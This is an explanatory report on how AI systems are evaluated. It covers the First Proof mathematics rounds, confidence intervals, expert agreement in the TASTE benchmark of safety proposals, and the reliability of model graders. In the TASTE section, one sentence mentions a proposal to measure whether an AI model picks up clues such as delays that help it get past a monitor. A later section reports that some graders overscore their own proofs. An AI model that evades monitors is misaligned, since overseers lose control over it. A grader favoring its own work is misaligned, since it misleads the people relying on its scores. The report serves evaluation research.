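In October, GPT-6 Astra alone cost $36, or about $5 per correct answer. The ProofCouncil harness cost $1,888 and solved two more problems, at an extra cost of about $926 each. Humanize cost about $2,000 and solved nothing. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power may become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. The October prices support this concern only in part, because a researcher who is content with seven correct answers out of ten can get them for $36.

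Checking the answers costs far more than producing them. Thirty mathematicians met for two days in June, and at a professor's pay of about $600 a day, their 60 days of work were worth about $36,000. Running all four systems cost about $9,100. ChatGPT's ten solutions cost $117 to produce, and their share of the grading would come to about $9,000. The grading figures are estimates of what the referees' time is worth, since they received only modest research funding. Abouzaid named the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the round's main findings, according to Harvard FAS's account.

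### What ten problems can show

A system that solves nine problems out of ten may have been lucky with the selection. A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a small number of problems, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If a system solves a share s of n problems, the 95 percent interval is

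[s + z²/(2n) ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For nine out of ten, s is 0.9 and n is 10. The interval has a midpoint of 0.789 and a margin of 0.193 on each side, so it runs from 60 to 98 percent. The midpoint is lower than 90 percent because a high score has more room for error below it than above it.

| System (October) | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | 60–98% |
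| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 40–89% |
| MerLean | 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| Siege | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Humanize | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |

The intervals for ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra overlap a great deal, but comparing intervals is crude because both systems worked on the same problems. It is better to compare them on the problems that only one of them solved. ProofCouncil missed one problem. If GPT-6 Astra missed it too, ProofCouncil leads by two problems to none. If GPT-6 Astra solved it, ProofCouncil leads by three to one. If the systems were equally good, each of these problems would be like a coin toss, and ProofCouncil would do at least this well 25 percent of the time in the first case and 31 percent in the second.

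The June results make the advantage more convincing. Of the nine problems that both answered, ProofCouncil passed two that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, and failed none that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed. Over the two rounds, ProofCouncil leads four to none or five to one, and chance would produce such a lead about 6 or 11 percent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the harness adds something to a single prompt, if one accepts pooling results from two versions of the harness and two base models.

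The evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better than MerLean is weaker than the gap of three problems suggests. Even if GPT-6 Astra solved everything that MerLean solved, two equally good systems would produce such a result one time in eight.

Humanize is the clearest case, since its interval does not overlap with that of GPT-6 Astra or ProofCouncil. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks in May. The reviewers thought Humanize was generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind. The gap in the scores is too large to attribute to an unlucky set of ten problems. But First Proof tested one open-weight model in one harness, apparently without web search, so it is less clear how much of the gap comes from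 the model itself. The next round, in January 2027, will test open-weight systems separately to find out how they fail.

Progress between rounds is even harder to measure than differences between systems. No problem appeared in both June and October, so the results can't be paired. The intervals for OpenAI's five passes in June (24 to 76 percent) and seven in October (40 to 89 percent) overlap widely. The standard for passing also changed, from an editor's verdict of at least minor revisions to an average score of at least 0.5. OpenAI's newer model may well be much better at research mathematics, and other evidence might show that it is, but a rise from five passes to seven on different problems is weak evidence of it.

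The Wilson interval also leaves out some sources of error. It treats the ten problems as a random sample from a larger collection, but the organizers chose them for balance, and in June they did so after trial runs on other models. It assumes that every verdict is correct, although one mistaken verdict changes a system's score by 10 percentage points. Each system had only one run, so a server error could make it miss a problem, as happened to ProofCouncil in June.

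First Proof would need around 60 problems to measure a success rate near 80 percent to within about 10 points either way. At ten problems and 60 expert-days of grading per round, that would take six rounds and about 360 expert-days. The developers would almost certainly have replaced every system in the test before the last round ended.

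## How far experts agree when no single answer is right

The referees in First Proof's second round agreed on the pass-or-fail decision for 38 of 39 solutions, partly because a proof is either correct or incorrect. A research proposal has no such clear test, so graders have to rely on expert judgment, and agreement between experts is the main evidence that this judgment can be trusted.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can tell good AI safety proposals from bad ones. Experts often disagree about such proposals, so the researchers looked for cases where experts agree and used the experts' preferences as the answer key.

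### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Baig and colleagues first gave it 93 project proposals by human researchers and had it work out which questions might have prompted them. They added questions of their own and discarded weak ones, leaving 45, and the model wrote three proposals for each. One question was how to anticipate attacks on a monitoring system when nobody has designed tests for them. One of the model's proposals was to measure whether an AI model inside such a system picks up clues, such as delays, that help it get past the monitor.

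Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four of them handled each question, in three steps:

1. Each researcher scored the three proposals alone and reported weak, medium or strong confidence.
2. The four split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each researcher revised his or her own scores.

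The two pairs never discussed the question with each other, so agreement between them can't come from one pair persuading the other. The schedule allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every five questions, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where the project announced *TASTE*, arrived at the same figure and doubted that it was enough time to form a considered opinion.

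The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preference of someone in the other pair. Random choices would match 50 percent of the time.

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

According to the paper's abstract, discussion and the confidence filter together raised agreement from 53 to 68 percent. Discussion without the filter did not raise it. One possible explanation is that a researcher who hears a good objection drops from strong to medium confidence, so the strong group keeps the preferences that survived a challenge. Discussion may also have pulled each pair toward its own view, which would make the two pairs less alike.

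Chance could explain much of the pattern too. The 68 percent figure comes from 58 comparisons (Wilson interval 55 to 79 percent), and the 59 percent before discussion comes from 70 (47 to 70 percent). One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that researcher's agreement with the others was only 2 points higher after the filter and the discussion than before. But Baig and colleagues found that averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57 percent, so discussion seems to do more than cancel out random errors.

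Baig and colleagues also had the model Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by cause, using transcripts of the discussions. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17 percent of cases, the text was confusing in 6 percent, and ignorance of earlier work caused 9 percent. Conversation can clear up misunderstandings like these. But two careful people can disagree indefinitely when they have different expectations, for example about how well a technique will generalize (23 percent), or when they give different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21 percent).

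### The final benchmark and the models' scores

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored them at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. They also paired proposals written for different questions, because researchers had few clear preferences between proposals for the same question. Four proposals dominated the resulting 166 pairs, with one appearing 40 times. Limiting each proposal to ten appearances left 92 pairs.

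Often only the person who set a pair's label had read both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with that person, and checked which score was higher. The result matched the label in 77 percent of the 85 pairs without tied scores. In the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had rated both proposals, that researcher's ratings agreed with the label 83 percent of the time.

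The 19 AI models, released between October 2025 and July 2026, scored from 41 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 60 percent (Fable 5, which chose correctly on 55 of 92 pairs). A model that guesses would get at least 55 right about 4 percent of the time, and the best of 19 independent guessers would do so about half the time. Fable 5's result is a little more convincing than this suggests, because its score rose from 48 to 60 percent as its reasoning effort increased. It did much better on pairs from different questions (69 percent) than on the 18 pairs from the same question (31 percent), apparently because it gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question. The researchers had instructed both the graders and the model not to do this.

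The comparison with humans is less clear than the figures of 60 and 77 percent suggest. Another commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. One of the developers replied that it might be fairer to say the models are worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Removing the four most frequent proposals also shrinks the gap. On the remaining 52 pairs, human agreement is about 70 percent and Fable 5 scores 62 percent.

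### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two graders each pick it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Solving for a gives a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) ÷ 2.

| Judgments | Agreement | Implied accuracy a |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 0.62 |
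| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 0.80 |
| Final benchmark | 77% | 0.87 |
| Final benchmark without the four frequent proposals | 70% | 0.82 |

Small differences in agreement near 50 percent correspond to large differences in accuracy. Two graders who are each right 62 percent of the time would agree 53 percent of the time, while agreement of 50 percent implies that each is right only half the time. The figures are noisy enough that the formula has no solution for the 49 percent agreement after discussion.

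If TASTE's labels are right 87 percent of the time, a judge who always picked the better proposal would score 87 percent, and a model that scored 60 percent would be picking the better proposal about 64 percent of the time.

The two graders need not be equally good. If one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which can't exceed either a or b when both do better than chance. Agreement of 77 percent therefore means that the researchers who checked the labels were right at least 77 percent of the time on those pairs. Across all pairs before discussion, the implied accuracy was only 62 percent. The confidence filter did not apply to these researchers, so it probably worked largely by selecting easier pairs, and not just more reliable graders.

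All of this assumes that the graders make their mistakes independently. Suppose that in 40 of 100 pairs, one proposal uses a fashionable technique, and both graders always choose it, though it is better only half the time. On the other 60 pairs, each grader is right 62 percent of the time, and the two agree 53 percent of the time. They agree on about 72 of the 100 pairs overall, so the formula gives an accuracy of 83 percent. Their true accuracy is 57 percent, lower than it would be without the shared preference.

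The researchers in TASTE may have acquired shared preferences, because they came from one fellowship program and one research center and all worked from the same written instructions. Nobody has measured how much this matters. To find out, someone would have to carry out some of the proposals or recruit graders with a very different background.

The formula also assumes that a true verdict exists. If one researcher cares mostly about novelty and another about feasibility, both may apply their own standards perfectly and still disagree. Low agreement then doesn't mean that either of them is a poor judge.

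### Correcting for chance

With two equally common verdicts, random graders agree half the time. When one verdict is much more common, they agree more often. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than that. In the following example, two referees grade the same 100 answers.

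| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| A fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two referees each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 76. If they had each passed 80 at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. If each had passed 50 answers and they still agreed on 76, chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa would be 0.52. Kappa is low in the first case because the referees rarely agree on which answers fail. Both fail 8 answers, and only one of them fails each of another 24.

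In TASTE, each verdict is a choice between two proposals in arbitrary order, so chance agreement is 50 percent. Kappa corrects for chance, so it is a better measure of how far the researchers were from a common standard. Agreement of 53, 68 and 77 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.06, 0.36 and 0.54.

Readers can easily confuse percent agreement with kappa. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists the human agreement reported for several tests of AI-written research reports. One test reports 84 percent agreement and another a kappa of 0.87. With two equally common verdicts, a kappa of 0.87 means agreement on 93.5 percent of cases, so the second test's agreement would be higher than the first's even though the two reported figures look about equal.

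Kappa corrects only for lucky agreement. Two graders who always pick the fashionable technique have a kappa of 1, however often they are wrong.

### What filtering for agreement leaves out

After discussion, the researchers in TASTE expressed 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They held 65 of these with strong confidence, and in 19 of those the scores were at least two points apart. The benchmark draws on these 19, about 5 percent of the 353. They are the clearest preferences, and most choices a research manager faces are closer.

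On choices made with medium or weak confidence, experts agreed less than 50 percent of the time after discussion. They may have no common standard for these choices, or ten minutes per proposal may be too little time to apply one. In either case, a model could score perfectly on TASTE and still be no help with a close decision. Measuring whether a model can help with close decisions requires a different test, perhaps one in which the model predicts how experts will split instead of which proposal will win.

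Filtering also leaves a few researchers supplying most of the answer key, because researchers differ in how often they feel confident and how widely they spread their scores. Two of the ten supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four supplied none. A model that does well is therefore mainly predicting the preferences of those two researchers, although others checked those preferences.

The 77 percent figure may be slightly too high as well, because Baig and colleagues compared several combinations of confidence, discussion and score gap before settling on one with high agreement. They did not select pairs by whether other researchers agreed with the label, which would have been circular. When they chose at random which pairs of the frequent proposals to remove, the result varied from 70 to 82 percent.

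Leaving the data unfiltered can make results hard to interpret. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, the researchers compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each side won about half the time. Agreement among the researchers was also about 50 percent, so they might not have noticed even a large difference in quality, and the even result doesn't show that the two kinds of proposal are equally good. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

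### How the comparison and the question change the verdict

Hwang and colleagues show how much an agreement rate depends on what graders compare. They hired five experts, four of them computer scientists, to judge AI-written literature reports for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real computer science questions. For each question, an expert read reports from three of six AI systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0 percent of pairs of reports.

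Ties account for much of the disagreement, because a win from one expert and a tie from the other count as different verdicts. Hwang and colleagues report that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement to 82.9 percent. But the experts disagreed on 45 percent of pairs, so half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5 percent. The reported figure is consistent with giving these cases full credit. If so, the experts picked opposite winners in about 17 percent of cases.

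The choice of systems matters too.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| All six | 55.0% |
| The best two | 55.3% |
| One good, one middling, one poor | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |

Agreement rises by 18 points even though the experts and instructions stay the same. The two-point score gap in TASTE works in a similar way. An agreement rate therefore depends on both the graders and the material, so 77 percent on one test may reflect less common ground than 55 percent on another.

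How well a model grader agrees with experts also depends on what the experts are asked. ScholarQA-CS2's grader scores each report on coverage, relevance and two aspects of citation. In one part of the study, its coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences in only 25.0 percent of comparisons, but matched their direct ratings of coverage in 58.3 percent. Anyone who tested the coverage scores only against overall preferences would have wrongly concluded that they were nearly useless. The experts also disagreed about what makes a report good. One expert's overall preferences mostly followed relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

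Hwang and colleagues also varied the depth of expertise. In one setting, experts chose questions close to their own field. In the other, experts wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. The model grader's overall score matched the first group's preferences 65.0 percent of the time and the second group's 57.3 percent. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the model judges more like a general researcher than a specialist. The evidence is weak because the settings had only 60 and 75 comparisons, used different questions, and differed in one of the AI systems.

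In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 cases in which they and the model disagreed about whether a passage was relevant. They stood by their own answer about 15 to 17 percent of the time, both on their specialist topics and on topics that were only familiar to them. They more often switched to the model's answer on the familiar topics, and more often called the difference subjective on their specialist topics, where they knew enough to see that both answers were defensible.

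Even unreliable preferences can rank AI systems if there are enough of them. If an expert picks the better system's report only 60 percent of the time, the better system will still win a majority of 100 independent comparisons about 97 percent of the time. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend overall preferences for comparing systems, but not for judging single reports. More comparisons reduce random error, but they can't remove a preference that all the experts share.

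### Climate experts and familiar answers

A shared preference of this kind may have affected *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind project on climate questions. The project recruited 40 climate researchers, mostly PhD students and postdocs, and 17 volunteers who run public workshops on climate science. Both groups edited answers drafted by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then compared pairs of answers, never judging their own. Six senior academics oversaw the work.

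The participants made 8,654 comparisons, but for most questions these did not produce a clean ranking. Answer A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, even when every grader is consistent. Suppose three graders rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B because one values accuracy, one clarity and one the quality of the sources. Each comparison then goes two votes to one, which produces the cycle.

The most popular answer can also be wrong. On one question about a large set of climate simulations and the models behind them, the answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the atmospheric model, according to the analysis Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote while drafting the rubric. Huebscher and colleagues therefore used the graders' reasons as well as their votes to build rubrics, which the senior academics then corrected.

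The younger researchers later compared answers from four AI models and the best human-edited answers. Huebscher and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. The academics judged 72 comparisons on which the younger researchers and a model grader had disagreed.

| Source of the answer | Rating by younger researchers | Rating by senior academics |
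|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1115 | 1149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1015 | 943 |
| Human-edited | 1015 | 910 |
| OpenAI o3 | 950 | 959 |
| GPT-5 | 906 | 1040 |

GPT-5 came last with the younger researchers and second with the academics. Based on the ratings, the younger researchers would be expected to prefer it to a human-edited answer 35 percent of the time, and the academics 68 percent of the time.

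Huebscher and colleagues suspect *familiarity bias*, because the younger researchers had already edited and compared many answers drafted by Gemini, while GPT-5 writes more tersely and uses more mathematical notation. If they are right, the younger researchers could have agreed closely with one another and still been wrong in the same direction. But the younger researchers also marked GPT-5 down for its lack of images, which the academics considered secondary, so part of the difference may come from what the two groups wanted from an answer. The academics' ratings are also uncertain by more than 100 points either way. The 72 comparisons were all disputed cases, so they don't show how often the two groups would agree overall.

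### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Asking experts a narrower question can increase agreement. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) observe that philosophers rarely settle whether a theory is true but often agree on which objections to it are serious. They collected 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as correctness, clarity, strength (how well it attacks its target) and centrality (how much the target matters to the text), and gave an overall score.

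In one text, a moral duty is supposed to follow from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because a report of someone's belief is still a plain fact. Another critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. It received 0.95, 1 and 1. The experts could agree about both critiques without settling whether facts can ever imply duties.

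Splitting a judgment into parts does not always increase agreement. Four experts gave a critique of a text on voting systems overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35, but their scores for strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94. Experts may disagree about whether a limited objection is a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on a major one. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise using only the product of strength and centrality.

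When two experts' scores differ widely, they discuss the critique, and either may add a revised rating. Cooper and colleagues keep the original ratings, so anyone can check what the discussion changed. But Emery Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and at least 444 critiques have only a single rating. The answer key for those critiques is one expert's opinion, and no agreement rate is available.

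Existing peer reviews are a cheaper source of expert judgment. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and labels them with the reviewers' soundness scores. It has about twelve times as many items as TASTE. However, the reviewers scored finished papers, so a low score may reflect a badly run experiment rather than a bad idea.

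## Language models as graders, with and without the human solution

Grading took about 1.5 expert-days per solution in First Proof's June round. Larger tests mostly use model graders, which can mark thousands of answers overnight. How reliable their grades are depends largely on whether the grading model could have solved the problem itself and whether it is given a correct solution.

### What a model grader receives and returns

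A model grader's prompt contains the answer to be graded, instructions and a scale. It usually also includes the question, and sometimes a rubric or a reference solution. The model returns a verdict or a number. In *QEDBench*, for example, the prompt instructs the model to act as a strict academic evaluator, provides a rubric and the proof to be graded, and allows six scores between 0 and 1. The prompt does not include a reference solution.

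*GPBam* (2026), a test built on German public law exams, has three models grade each AI-written essay using the case and its reference solution. It takes the median of their scores, so one unusually harsh or lenient grader has little effect. The test also submits three control answers for each case: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A sound grader should give the matching solution nearly full marks and the other two almost none. If the solution to a different case scores well, the grader is probably rewarding legal style. This check requires no grading by hand.

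Researchers usually test a model grader by comparing its scores with those of experts. They report the average size of its errors, its *bias* (whether it scores too high or too low on average), and how well its ranking of the answers matches the experts' ranking. A grader can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose experts give four proofs 1, 3, 5 and 7 points. A grader that gives every proof 4 points has no bias, but its scores don't separate good proofs from bad ones. A grader that gives them 0, 2, 4 and 6 points ranks them perfectly but scores each one a point too low.

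Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) found something close to the first case in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, where five models marked 55 scripts of short physics essays. Without examples, the models gave much lower marks than the human markers. After seeing marked sample essays, the models gave average marks that were, on average, within 3.2 points out of 100 of the human average, but their rankings of the scripts were still almost unrelated to the human ranking. They seem to have learned from the samples that most scripts get about 65. The five human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, so there was little for a model to match.

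### Graders that cannot solve the problem

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ask how a student who can't answer an exam question could grade others' answers without a key. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts labeled each response correct or incorrect using a human-written solution, and the researchers dropped the 13 percent of responses without a clear verdict.

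Five of the models then graded the responses. Each graded them without a reference, with a reference it had written, and with the human reference. The table shows three graders' agreement with the analysts, split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly. The scores appear to be corrected for chance, like kappa.

| Grader | Its own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
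|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

All three models graded poorly on questions they had answered wrong, and a human reference removed most of that disadvantage. References they wrote themselves helped much less, presumably because a model that can't solve a problem writes a wrong solution and then grades against it. GPT-4o could answer most of the questions, so its overall agreement of 0.48 without a reference obscures how poorly it graded the ones it got wrong. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, agreed with the analysts more closely when it had good references than GPT-4o did with its own.

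Reference answers written by a model can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a well-known test of chatbots, and found 15 wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0. The correct area is 3; GPT-4 had written +3 instead of −3 in the formula.

The benefit of the human reference may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The analysts used the same human solutions as the model graders that were given a reference, so if a solution had been wrong, both would probably have made the same mistake and counted as agreeing. Krumdick and colleagues had each solution in their new business and finance set verified at least twice, so shared errors probably account for only a little of the gain.

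In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested graders in three languages and found that those without a reference tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85 percent of the verdicts in some settings, though usually fewer. For answers that people had also judged, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts.

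A grader without a reference can try to solve the problem before scoring. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this on 1,920 computer programs, using software tests to establish which ones worked. Committing to a solution first improved every grader that could do the task, and made the smallest one worse. The pass rate from a grader without a reference also depends partly on how its instructions are worded. When the researchers changed one word to make the instructions lenient instead of strict, graders from the Llama and Mistral families went from rejecting too many programs to accepting too many.

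### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A proof can be partly right, so a grader has to decide how much credit it deserves. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, ProofBench, to find out what a model needs to grade this way. It has 145 problems from six mathematics competitions and 435 solutions by three AI models. Experts scored each solution from 0 to 7 with a rubric, which the study calls a marking scheme.

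Ma and colleagues then had six models grade the solutions with different material in the prompt. The table gives the average distance from the expert score, in points.

| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
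| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The reference improved every grader, but the marking scheme improved each of them more. For five of the six, the scheme worked slightly better alone than with the reference. A reference shows what a complete proof looks like, but not how many points a partial proof should get. Without either document, o3 overscored the weakest proofs (those with expert scores from 0 to 2) by 1.7 points on average.

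Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the marking schemes from the reference solutions, so a grader with only the scheme still had the main steps of the human proof, and its results don't show that graders can do without the human solution. The experts also graded with these schemes, which favors a model that has them. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its scores moved away from the experts', even when the same model had written the new scheme. A scheme therefore partly conveys a convention for awarding points, which another group of experts might not share.

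Some graders also favored their own proofs. With both documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many and o3's proofs 0.09 too few. DeepSeek-R1 also overscored its own proofs, but o3 did not. Test-makers comparing several systems should be wary of using one of them as the grader unless it has passed a check like this one.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested newer models on planted errors. They took the reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added errors that should lose a chosen number of points, which gave 48 flawed or correct solutions with known grades. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes large differences in score more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. The best model reached 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the solution, and no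 model reached 0.70 even with the reference and the marking scheme.

On average, the two documents raised agreement by only 0.06. This is surprisingly little, because the flawed solutions were altered copies of the reference, so a careful reader could have found many of the errors by comparing the two line by line. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse with the documents. Ospanov and colleagues report that these models often couldn't follow the reference and made things up.

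### Passing wrong proofs and failing right ones

A grader who has to pass or fail an answer can make two kinds of mistake, and averages can hide both. *False acceptance* is passing a wrong answer, and its rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader passes. *False rejection* is failing a correct answer, and its rate is the share of correct answers that the grader fails.

QEDBench had seven models grade proofs that five AI systems wrote for 272 university-level problems. Human experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. Three of the graders compare with the experts as follows.

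| Grader | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human pass rate, but partly because the correct proofs it rejected offset some of the wrong ones it passed. It rejected 12.3 percent of the correct proofs, more than any other grader. Of 1,000 proofs, the experts judged 677 correct and 323 wrong. DeepSeek-V3 passed about 594 of the correct ones and 128 of the wrong ones, 722 in total. Its pass rate was only 4.5 points too high, but more than one in six of the proofs it passed were wrong.

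The direction of the bias depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were too high by 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, the scores from DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too low by about 0.15. Experts in that field let authors skip routine steps, but these models apparently did not. Anyone comparing an AI system's scores across subjects would mistake part of this bias for a difference in the system's ability.

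One proof about a number system that extends the fractions had to show that a certain map leaves every fraction unchanged, but it assumed this in its argument. The human expert noticed and gave the proof half marks, while all seven models missed the circularity. Each sentence in such a proof can look fine on its own, so a grader has to track which statements depend on which. A reference solution might have helped by showing a non-circular argument for that step, but QEDBench did not test this.

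### When the reference is false or incomplete

A grader that does better with a reference solution may be checking the answer more intelligently or just comparing it with the reference. To distinguish these possibilities, Yeadon and colleagues gave graders deliberately false reference solutions. They used 1,151 questions from school exams and university textbooks, with answers by GPT-3.5 and marks from three people. A model made each false solution by changing the true one in an obvious way, for example by flipping a sign or multiplying the result by ten.

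The five models' grading error averaged 12.7 percent of the available marks with no solution, 8.3 percent with the true solution and 31.6 percent with the false one. The human markers differed from their majority verdict by 5.1 percent.

The true solution improved the models' grading almost entirely on flawed answers, because they already recognized most correct answers without it. On the 652 answers that had earned full marks from the human markers, the models' average error was about 8 percent with or without the solution. This implies that having the solution reduced the error on the remaining answers from about 19 to 8 percent.

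With a false key, the five models underscored answers that deserved full marks by 29 to 60 percent of the marks. A grader that only checked the physics would have given these answers nearly full marks, while one that only followed the key would have given them almost none. The models could still partly tell better answers from worse ones, as the correlation between their ranking and the human one fell only from 0.89 with the true key to 0.77 with the false one. Some of their deference to the key came from the prompt, which told them to compare each answer with the supplied solution and mark strictly. On simple factual questions, a model that already knows the answer may instead ignore a key that contradicts it.

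These figures show roughly how reliable a set of references has to be. If a share e of the references is false, the expected error is 8.3 percent plus e times the difference of 23.3 points. This exceeds the 12.7 percent for grading with no reference when e is more than about 19 percent. Some of the answer keys described earlier were near or above that level, including the chemistry and biology part of Humanity's Last Exam. The threshold is specific to this experiment and would be lower for stronger graders, which need a key less. A subtle error in a real key might also be harder to notice than a result that is ten times too large.

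A reference can also be true but leave out other good answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined pass-or-fail grading of 624 short answers against references and found that 5 wrong answers passed and 66 correct ones failed, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 factually correct answers that the references did not cover, model graders with only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while graders that had looked up relevant facts gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78. A match with a reference is therefore good evidence that a short answer is right, but a mismatch may only mean that the reference is incomplete.

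*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares question answering, where there is one right answer, with summarization, where many different texts are acceptable. On question answering, the grader's *balanced accuracy* (the average of its success rates on correct and on wrong answers) was 64.5 percent with no help, 85.2 percent with background facts and 91.9 percent with the reference answer. Part of the grading was easy with the reference answer, because a correct answer simply repeated it. On summaries, a reference summary led the grader to mark correct sentences as errors. The evidence for this harm is weak, because the effect was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods. But it fits the incomplete references, and it suggests that it is risky to put a human literature report or research plan in a grader's prompt without a warning that other answers may be as good.

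### One prompt or several steps

Test-makers often try to improve a model grader by splitting its work into steps. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five grading methods. The simplest puts the whole rubric into one prompt and asks for a score. The other four are having a model rewrite the rubric, grading each item in a separate call, breaking the rubric into weighted subcriteria, and using software to search for a better prompt. They tested the methods on school essays, biology answers, logs of AI agents ordering DNA, and replies to harmful requests.

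The single rubric was the most accurate method overall. RAND reports that its average error was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of baseline graders. But those baselines also used a single rubric, with smaller or specialized models, so the difference mostly reflects the better model. The evidence for using a simple method comes from the comparison among the five methods, but two of the elaborate ones were tuned on examples that language models had written and graded, and mistakes in those examples may have carried over. RAND also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

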